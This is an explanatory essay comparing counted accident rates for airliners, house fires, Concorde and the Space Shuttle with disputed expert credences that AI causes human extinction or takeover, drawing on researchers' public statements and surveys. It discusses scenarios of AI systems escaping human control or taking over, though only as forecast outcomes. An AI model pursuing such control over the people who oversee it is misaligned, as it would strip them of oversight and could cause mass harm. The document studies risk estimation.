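# Measured accident rates and disputed estimates of AI catastrophe: what comparisons with plane crashes and house fires can show

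## The plane comparison and two kinds of probability

Arguments for caution about artificial intelligence often compare it with air travel. Almost nobody would board a plane if the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The argument goes that humanity should be at least as reluctant to build AI systems whose own builders see a similar chance that they will kill everyone. The comparison became popular in March 2023, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, opened a *New York Times* essay with it. Lohre reproduces the passage in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. They took the 10% from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. According to the essay, half of those researchers gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss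 of power.

Later versions of the comparison use the same 10% figure in a different scenario. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an imaginary head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the company's next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, and that nobody at Boeing has yet worked out how to prevent it.

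People use the comparison for two purposes, which depend on different assumptions. One is to convey how serious a given percentage is. A ten per cent risk sounds small in a newspaper but enormous to someone about to board a plane, and a speaker who only wants to correct the first impression just needs readers to understand what a crash is. Hinton says he uses his bus comparison this way. He told the *Guardian* that he gives numbers to say that the risk is serious, and Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports him adding that we do not know how serious.

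The comparison's other purpose is to argue that, since you would not board the plane, we should not go ahead with AI. For that argument to work, the 10% for AI must also be the kind of number a passenger could sensibly act on.

### Accident rates and credences

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of exposures, or occasions when an accident could have happened. If a hypothetical airline made ten million flights and two of them crashed, its accident rate would be 0.2 crashes per million flights. Anyone who doubts the rate can recount the flights and crashes in the records.

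Nobody can measure a rate this way for an AI catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and mass death from AI. None has happened, so the count would be zero, and it is unclear what to divide it by, since years, AI models and training runs are all possible choices.

The researchers report credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen or has happened, stated as a number from 0 to 1. A juror who thinks it 80% likely that the defendant committed the crime has a credence of 0.8, even though there is only one defendant and no set of repeated cases in which to measure a frequency. In conversation, AI researchers call their credence in a catastrophe their "p(doom)", often without saying what would count as doom or by when it would happen.

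Two clerks who work from the same flight records and agree on what counts as a flight and what counts as a crash must arrive at the same accident rate. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point to. Two AI researchers, however, can read the same papers, discuss them for a week, and still end with credences of 0.01 and 0.9. One of them may have reasoned badly, but neither has made an arithmetic error that the other could point to.

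Like the AI estimate, the 10% in the plane story must be an opinion rather than an accident rate, though the usual statement of the comparison hides this. No airline runs a service on which one flight in ten crashes, so the engineers cannot have taken their figure from the records of the aircraft they are discussing. The story therefore compares one credence with another. The difference is that readers know aviation has test flights, parts with measured failure rates and decades of earlier aircraft whose crashes investigators have explained. They also know (roughly) that when aircraft engineers are worried, there tends to be something to worry about. The story mentions none of this, but this background knowledge may be much of the reason readers find it persuasive.

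### The statements of September 2026

The number and the comparison reached a much larger audience in early September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned with a post on X accusing both of gambling with people's lives. Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, publicly agreed with him. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, referring to the chance of AI killing all humans.

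This estimate is fairly well specified for a p(doom) figure, with an event (everyone dies), a deadline (ten years) and a cause. In the longer quotation in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and says that he fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve their successors. He says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping such a system aligned with human intentions. But ">10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with a credence of 11% or 60%.

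The 10% figure is Hubinger's own. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Anthropic has not officially assigned that probability to extinction. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and places the danger "this decade", though the article itself reports Hubinger correctly. The summary may combine his estimate with a statement by Coxon, who had written of the end of the decade. This error moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030, which on most views of AI makes the claim a good deal stronger. An accident rate "per million flights" includes its denominator, so a careless reader is less likely to change it.

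Hinton appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him about Hubinger's figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that a 10% chance seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" because humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than it is. He also said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%.

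Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk may be consistent with his view that 1% is too low. To say 1% is to be 99% sure that things will go well, or at least not that badly, and a person with no method for estimating the risk has no right to be so sure. Ignorance might therefore rule out the confident answers at both ends and leave the middle open. Hinton had made a similar point in an April 2025 interview, where, as Fortune quotes him, he said the probability of AI taking control was very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%. But this argument supports only a wide range and gives no reason to prefer 10% to 4% or to 40%. In the same interview, Hinton called his own figure of 10% to 20% a "wild guess".

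It is also unclear which event the 10% to 20% refers to. In the *Fortune* report, it is the chance that AI systems take over. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, it is the chance of "catastrophic harm", and Hinton describes it as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. Infobae reports it as the chance of human extinction in the coming decades. Journalists probably introduced some of these differences. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, so the chance of any takeover can't be lower than the chance of one that kills everyone, and it may be a good deal higher. An accident investigator would not use the same rate for hard landings and fatal crashes.

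Jensen Huang quickly objected that a number does not become scientific just because a scientist says it (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models. Jake Gold, an engineer, makes the case more carefully in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had earlier outbreaks to compare and populations to study, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks people who work on AI should describe the dangers without giving percentages.

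Gold and Huang are right about where the numbers come from, and Hinton agrees with them, but that doesn't show the numbers are too high. Huang himself gives a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030, as NDTV Profit reports. That is also a credence, based on no more counting than Hinton's, and it is a much stronger claim. This objection doesn't apply to Gold, who asks for no numbers. The economist Tim Harford takes no side on the level of risk in a *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026. He notes that with enough data, people make useful forecasts even of complicated things like traffic and weather, but he asks what a sensible estimate for human extinction would even look like.

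### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew this contrast in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know the odds and "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't. People can sometimes work out the odds from the set-up, as with a fair die, but more often they learn them by counting outcomes in a large number of similar cases. Knight gave the example of champagne bottles, some of which burst in the cellar. No one can say which bottles will burst, but a producer who knows that a steady fraction will burst can enter the loss as a cost. Similarly, the owner of one building cannot know whether it will burn, but a company that insures thousands of buildings can predict its total losses well enough to set a premium.

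Uncertainty, for Knight, begins where the case is too unlike others to be grouped with them. He had business decisions in mind, such as whether to build a factory for a product that nobody has yet sold. He did not think that people in this position fall silent. They form an estimate, and they also form a view of how far to trust it, and then they act. What they lack is a group of similar cases to check it against. (Whether an estimate of this sort deserves to be called a probability at all is something philosophers and statisticians were arguing about within a few years of his book.)

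Airline crashes and house fires are clear examples of what Knight called risk, and an AI catastrophe is about as clear a case of what he called uncertainty. An airliner of a new design falls in between, because on the day of its first flight it has no accident record of its own, though most of its parts and all of its predecessors have one. The Axios version of the plane comparison, which refers to Boeing and the next generation of aircraft, is closer to this middle ground than the 2023 version, and to that extent fairer. According to the same article, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, people who hear that figure compared to the chance of a plane crash will mistake an admission of ignorance for an accident rate.

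The difference matters partly because people use the numbers to make decisions. The standard way to decide under risk is to compute an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, which the owner can compare with the price of a precaution. The arithmetic is the same whether the probability came from a fire department's records or from someone's intuition.

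By the same formula, a 10% chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive means 800 million expected deaths. A 0.01% chance means 800,000, and a 99% chance means nearly eight billion. The highest of these probabilities is 9,900 times the lowest. Home insurers don't have to work with estimates that vary so widely. Even the researchers' lowest estimate implies many expected deaths, because so many lives are at stake.

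The plane comparison may mislead people about the evidence. A listener may assume that the AI researchers have records and tests like those of aircraft engineers, and the story includes no warning against this. A defender of the comparison can answer that the plane was only meant to show how large 10% is, and that Hinton, at least, has said publicly that he is guessing.

What should a prudent passenger do if the engineers' estimates of the chance of a crash range from 0.01% to 99%? The 2023 wording already left room for disagreement, since only half of the engineers give the plane a 10% chance of crashing and the passenger never hears from the rest. At a real airport, passengers who heard engineers disagree this widely would go home, because crashes are normally so rare that the disagreement itself is a sign of something badly wrong, and because they would lose little more than the price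 of the ticket. Neither reason applies to AI in its current form. AI has no normal accident rate against which the disagreement would stand out, and giving up or delaying the technology has drawbacks of its own. The passenger still has to decide whether to board, though, and showing that the 10% isn't based on counted crashes doesn't show that the plane is safe.

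## What the figures for plane crashes and house fires rest on

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. That is 1.32 accidents per million flights, or about one for every 760,000 flights.

### What counts as an accident

Most of those 51 accidents killed nobody. The most common were tail strikes (the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway), landing gear problems, planes running off the runway and damage on the ground. IATA counts an event if someone dies or if the aircraft suffers major structural damage, which means repairs costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. The aircraft must be a type with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kg, and it must be on a commercial flight. IATA excludes executive jets, military flights and test flights, so the rate leaves out the early test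 flights of a new design, which are probably its most dangerous.

IATA hasn't raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has slowly pushed less serious damage above it. IATA thinks its figures therefore understate the improvement in safety.

The 2025 rate from the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, is two-thirds higher, at 2.2 accidents per million flights (85 accidents on about 38 million flights). Most of the gap probably arises because ICAO also counts events in which someone is seriously injured, such as a flight attendant breaking a leg in turbulence, even if the plane is undamaged. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) uses the same definition for a wider group of aircraft, any model certified to carry more than 14 passengers. It lists 101 accidents, 26 of them involving turbulence. It classes four as midair collisions, including two in which the planes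 did not collide but cabin crew were seriously injured when their planes manoeuvred after a collision warning.

ICAO counted 4 fatal accidents in 2025, IATA 8 and the Flight Safety Foundation 12. That is a rate of 0.11 per million flights on ICAO's figures and 0.21 on IATA's. The counts differ because the organisations use different definitions, not because any of them miscounted. ICAO includes only scheduled flights, which may explain much of the difference. Any quoted accident rate therefore depends on whose definition it uses.

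### The margin of error

IATA counts flights rather than sampling them, but its accident rate is still an uncertain estimate of the underlying risk to passengers. The number of accidents in a single year depends partly on luck, such as whether a gust arrives just as the wheels touch down. When rare events happen independently of one another, the number in a year typically varies by about the square root of its average. For the 51 accidents in 2025, that is about 7. Statisticians usually allow twice that on either side, which gives a range of 37 to 65 accidents, or 0.96 to 1.68 per million flights. The rate for 2024 was 1.42, well inside that range, so the apparent improvement in 2025 may be due entirely to luck.

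The margin is much wider for fatal accidents because there are so few of them. With 8 in a year, the usual 95% range for the underlying average runs from about 3 to 16, or from one fatal accident per 11 million flights to one per 2.5 million. IATA gets a steadier figure, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, by averaging over 2021 to 2025, but this treats five different years as though they were alike.

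### The chance of dying on a flight

Passengers mostly want to know their chance of being killed, which none of these rates gives directly. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) compares several ways of measuring it. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has worked on the question for more than four decades. For most of that time he used death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight is killed. To calculate it, he weights each crash by the share of the people on board who died. A Boeing 737 that hits a mountain and kills everyone should count the same whether it was full or two-thirds empty, because the lesson about safety is the same, and with this weighting it does.

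The trouble is that passengers don't pick flights at random. More of them are on big planes than on small ones, and between 2008 and 2017 the planes that suffered deaths had an average of 62 passengers on board, against 102 for all scheduled flights. Death risk per flight therefore overstated the danger to the typical passenger. Barnett now prefers death risk per boarding, which is the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried, or the chance that the owner of a randomly chosen boarding pass did not survive the flight. (He asks in his slides why it took him 40 years to see this.)

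On this measure, flying has become much safer. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes Barnett's latest results, produced with Jan Reig Torra. Worldwide, one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one per 7.9 million in 2008–17 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. ICAO's figure for 2025 is close to the 2018–22 rate, at 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one per 12.8 million, but it seems to include people who weren't on board. ICAO attributes 260 deaths to a single accident, which matches the Flight Safety Foundation's count for the Air India crash in June 2025, when 241 people on board and 19 on the ground died.

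That crash also shows why the square-root rule does not work for deaths. The rule assumes that events are independent, but people on the same plane tend to die together. By IATA's count, two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths on board aircraft in 2025. Barnett calls statistical tests based on the number of deaths "all but useless" for this reason.

### The same sum for home fires

House fires are far more common than plane crashes, so chance affects their measured rate less and the quality of the records matters more. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* lists an estimated 343,000 fires in American residential buildings in 2024. FRED's *Housing Inventory Estimate*, which reproduces Census Bureau data, gives 146.7 million housing units for that year. That works out to 2.3 fires per thousand homes, or about one fire for every 430 homes.

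The square root of 343,000 is less than 600, so chance variation could hardly change this rate. The weak point is the estimate of 343,000 fires, which depends on what people report to fire departments and what the departments pass on. The National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit body that writes fire codes, makes its own estimates from a yearly survey of fire departments. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* gives the association's figures for deaths in home fires and deaths per thousand home fires, which together imply about 328,000 fires. That is within 5% of the Fire Administration's number, but this is a weak check because the Fire Administration uses the association's survey to scale up its own estimates.

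A reported house fire is usually much smaller than people imagine. Almost half of the fires in 2024 started with cooking. Going by the totals in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Fire Estimate Summaries (2014-2023)*, the average loss per fire in 2023 was about $33,000, and 2,890 people died, or roughly one per 50,000 homes. Someone who compares AI to a house fire might mean a reported fire, at one per 430 homes, or a fire death, which is more than a hundred times rarer.

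### Which rate applies to your flight

Even with a definition settled, the rate for all flights may be the wrong one for a particular flight. IATA's figures for 2025 vary a good deal from one group of flights to another:

| Group of flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51 | 1.32 |
| Jets | 36 | 1.03 |
| Turboprops | 15 | 4.08 |
| Airlines based in North Asia | 1 | 0.16 |
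| Airlines based in Africa | 7 | 7.86 |
| Jets, Commonwealth of Independent States | 0 | 0 |
| Turboprops, Commonwealth of Independent States | 4 | 64.86 |

IATA members had 0.72 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 3.09. Every flight belongs to several of these groups, so a passenger boarding a turboprop in Kazakhstan, a former Soviet republic in the Commonwealth of Independent States, could quote a rate of 1.32, 4.08 or 64.86, all based on real accident counts.

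Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a rate is taken and applied to a new case, and the new case always belongs to more than one such set. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from living there. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. The first rate implies that he should stay away and the second that he should go. Counting more Englishmen or more consumptives would not settle the question, but a count of consumptive Englishmen would help, if enough of them have gone.

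Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who thought all probabilities were frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. The four turboprop accidents in the Commonwealth of Independent States happened on only about 62,000 flights, a rate of about 65 per million. The year before, the same group had no accidents. A passenger who wants a rate based on flights similar to their own therefore has to accept one that chance can change this much from one year to the next.

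Barnett began with three groups of countries that he had used for earlier decades and tested whether the countries within each had similar risks. Those in the richest group did, but those in the other two did not, largely because of China and Eastern Europe. Passengers on Chinese airlines had a death risk of one in 79.6 million boardings, compared with one in 7.4 million for the rest of China's group. Barnett moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group and recalculated. This was reasonable, but he made the decision after seeing which countries had done well, and a country can do well for ten years partly by luck. In the next period, 2018 to 2022, 123 of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups of countries were on a single China Eastern Airlines flight. China may still belong in the safest group, but neither one crash nor a decade with few deaths can prove whether it does.

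The choice of period matters as much as the choice of country. In other slides, Barnett (2019) gives the death risk on American airlines as one in 2.2 million boardings for 1994–96 and one in 127.2 million for 2007–15. The records don't show which period gives the better estimate of current risk, so someone asked in 2016 about flying within the United States could have defended the newer figure by arguing that safety had improved, or a higher one by arguing that a few good years can make any airline look safer than it is.

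### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some records contain no accidents, which gives an accident rate of zero per flight, a figure nobody should believe. Barnett's table has such a rate for the poorer countries of Eastern Europe.

A run of flights without an accident can be used to estimate an upper limit on the accident rate. Suppose the chance of an accident on each flight is p, and that flights are independent. The chance of n flights without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if p were higher than 3/n, the chance of n flights without an accident would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because doctors often read that a treatment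 had caused no serious harm in, say, 30 patients. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a treatment that seriously harms one patient in ten.

Concorde's record illustrates the rule. The supersonic airliner entered service in January 1976, and nobody died on one for more than twenty-four years. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A tyre burst, a piece of it hit the wing and a fuel tank ruptured. All 109 people on board and four people on the ground died.

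Concorde had made roughly 90,000 flights by the time of its crash on 25 July 2000. Its measured rate of fatal accidents was zero the day before the crash and about 11 per million flights the day after, around sixty times IATA's average for 2021–25. The crash changed the estimate, but the aircraft was no more dangerous than before. Both estimates were poor because 90,000 flights are very few by the standards of aviation. Applied on 24 July, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 33 fatal accidents per million flights, which is consistent with the crash the next day.

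Those clean years were some evidence of safety, but not much. An aircraft type as safe as today's average airliner would have about a 98% chance of completing 90,000 flights without a fatal accident, compared with about 37% for a type with a true rate of 11 fatal accidents per million flights. The clean record was therefore less than three times as likely for the safer type as for the more dangerous one.

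The French investigators found better evidence in Concorde's record of tyre failures. They counted 57 earlier cases in which a tyre had burst or deflated. Twelve of these damaged the wing or the fuel tanks, and six punctured a tank. Counting punctured tanks instead of deaths would have given six events from which to estimate the risk.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators have to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, so they can't wait for an accident record like Concorde's. American and European rules require any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance translates as about one in a billion per flight hour.

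The number came partly from accident counts and partly from convention. The European guidance explains that airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that would be catastrophic, and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

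Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm this rate of one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without the failure, which is over 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or over 340 years for a thousand of them. Flight testing of a new airliner usually lasts a few thousand hours. Three thousand hours without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is probably below about one per thousand hours, which is a million times the target.

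Engineers instead reach the one-in-a-billion figure by multiplication. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion, as long as the failures are independent. In July 1989 an engine in the tail of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. More than a hundred people died when the plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. The individual failure rates may have been accurate, but the assumption that nothing would disable all three systems together, an unmeasured judgement about the design, was wrong.

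Software makes this worse, since three copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined alternatives to long tests. One was to have separate teams write different programs for the same task, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. In an earlier experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of one program. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that showing failures to be independent to the required degree would take tests as long as those the method was meant to avoid.

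Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no firm initial opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. On their model, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion already observed. Someone who starts with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident than this, but people who don't share those reasons need not accept the extra confidence.

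Airliners are about as safe as regulators hoped. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers and regulators establish that machines are safe, tries to explain why in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that tests and calculations cannot come close to showing that a new design will fail only once in a billion hours. In his view, the industry achieved that reliability by flying very similar aircraft for decades, investigating the crashes and changing the designs slowly. When regulators approve a new model, their confidence is justified mostly by the long record of the earlier models it resembles. Concorde fits this account fairly well, because it differed from ordinary airliners in almost every important respect and few Concordes ever flew.

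Downer's explanation raises the reference class problem again. To rely on the record of earlier aircraft, someone must judge that the new one is similar enough, and the record doesn't contain that judgement. The explanation also depends on the industry finding out why planes crash, which it does less thoroughly than its reputation suggests. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for only about 41% of the fatal airliner accidents of 2020 to 2024, though some investigations were no doubt still under way.

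### The Space Shuttle

NASA had very few flights to learn from when it estimated the risk of the Space Shuttle. In January 1986, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

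Part of this disagreement was about the reference class. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that engineers take far more care with a crewed vehicle. Their objection is a reason to expect a lower rate, but not one a thousand times lower.

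The Shuttle's record couldn't settle the argument between the engineers and the managers. All 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last had succeeded. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 8. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and almost 100% if the managers were right. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, but officials took the fact that the seals had held as a sign of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

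By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had lost 2 of 135 flights, or 1 in 68: *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. Two accidents are too few for a precise rate, and anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 is compatible with them, but they are enough to judge between the estimates that Feynman collected. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA later reanalyzed the design and put the risk of the earliest flights at around 1 in 10, so at least one real vehicle has fit the plane comparison.

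The Shuttle is closer to the AI case than any airliner is. At first, its engineers and managers had only a few flights to learn from, disagreed about which earlier machines to compare it with, and gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of a thousand. But they also had records of thousands of earlier rocket flights and could take the boosters apart after each launch. By the end of the program, there had been 135 flights and two losses, both of which were investigated.

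The uncertainty in AI estimates therefore differs from that in counted risks only in degree, but the difference is very large. For home fires, the two national estimates of the yearly total, which share some of their data, differ by less than 5%. For fatal plane crashes, changing the definition changes the rate by a factor of two, and for accidents of all kinds, changing the region changes it by a factor of about fifty. Estimates for the Shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000 before *Challenger*, and estimates for AI differ by a factor of 9,900, from 0.01% to 99%. The AI spread is about ten times the Shuttle's, but there is far less evidence to narrow it. If each year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as a trial, there have been almost four trials without a catastrophe, and the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 53% a year. Even that bound assumes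 that the AI systems of 2023 and those of 2030 belong in the same reference class. No record can correct the estimates for extinction, the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to make one.

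## How far apart the AI estimates are, and whether any can be checked

Two computer scientists gave the estimates at the ends of that range. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%, and below the chance that an asteroid does. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has put it at 99% and sometimes higher.

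LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about how people make dangerous machines safe. In May 2024 LeCun compared urgent worry about superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine existed, and that decades of careful engineering made them safe afterwards. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can keep control of a system far more intelligent than people forever, and that the first serious failure could be the last, which would leave engineers no chance to learn from decades of accidents as they did with aircraft.

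The people giving these estimates may also have different deadlines in mind. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade, 52% by 2100 and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. Someone who believed the risk was 1% a year could honestly give any of those figures as their p(doom).

### What the surveys asked

Surveys are easier to compare than interviews because the organisers have to write the question down. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The institute gave them months to argue and offered them money for persuading one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities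 are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind, though they put little trust in its numbers.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead sends its survey to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2023, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread of the answers. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that survey's averages, and the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles.

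More recently, in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community filled in a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk. In May and June, a standing panel of AI experts gave the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | When | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half 0.25% to 12% |
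| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half near 0 to 1% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts (1,321 answers) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%; mean 16.2%; middle 90% from 0 to 70% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%; mean 18.3%; middle half 1% to 25% |
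| 59 AI safety leaders and thinkers | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%; mean 34% |
| Experts on the institute's panel | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The highest median here is about 65 times the lowest, and answers within a single group can differ even more. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, some gave zero, and more than one in twenty gave 70% or higher.

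Concern among researchers probably grew between 2023 and 2024, but by less than the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey suggests. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across all the wordings.

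### Differences that come from the question

The surveys in the table asked about different outcomes. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people would count for the institute's panel but not for the 2022 tournament, which asked about extinction. If AI systems took permanent control and killed nobody, AI Impacts would count it but the institute wouldn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilization, which might not kill everyone because people live in so many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Grace writes in *FAQ* that she can't tell how much of her respondents' probability is for extinction and how much for disempowerment, but she suspects from their written comments that the share for extinction is low.

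Estimates are much higher when less harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, asked about 24 kinds of AI risk under business as usual, gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. An expert could consistently accept both these estimates and those of the institute's panel, which gave the death of over a tenth of humanity by 2030 a chance of 0.08% or 1%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

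That panel's estimates also varied with the assumed speed of AI progress. The experts gave 2% for the slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% for the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Their overall estimate depends on how likely they consider each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the panel's earlier results, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, but one reader has argued that it misreports the answers to that question.

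Individual researchers attach their own conditions to their estimates, and journalists often drop them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that followed Coxon's resignation. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no deadline. Anyone who ranks Williams as more pessimistic than Irving has to guess Irving's estimate for the next three years and Williams's estimate if regulation were coming.

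The wording of a question can change the estimates even when the event and the deadline seem clear. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The mean answer was 16.2%, the figure in the table, when the question was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. It was 19.4% when the question was about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the three-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce between random groups of that size, and there was a similar gap in the 2022 survey. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture.

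The third version added "within the next 100 years", and the mean was 14.4%. Researchers may expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they may have given little thought to the deadline.

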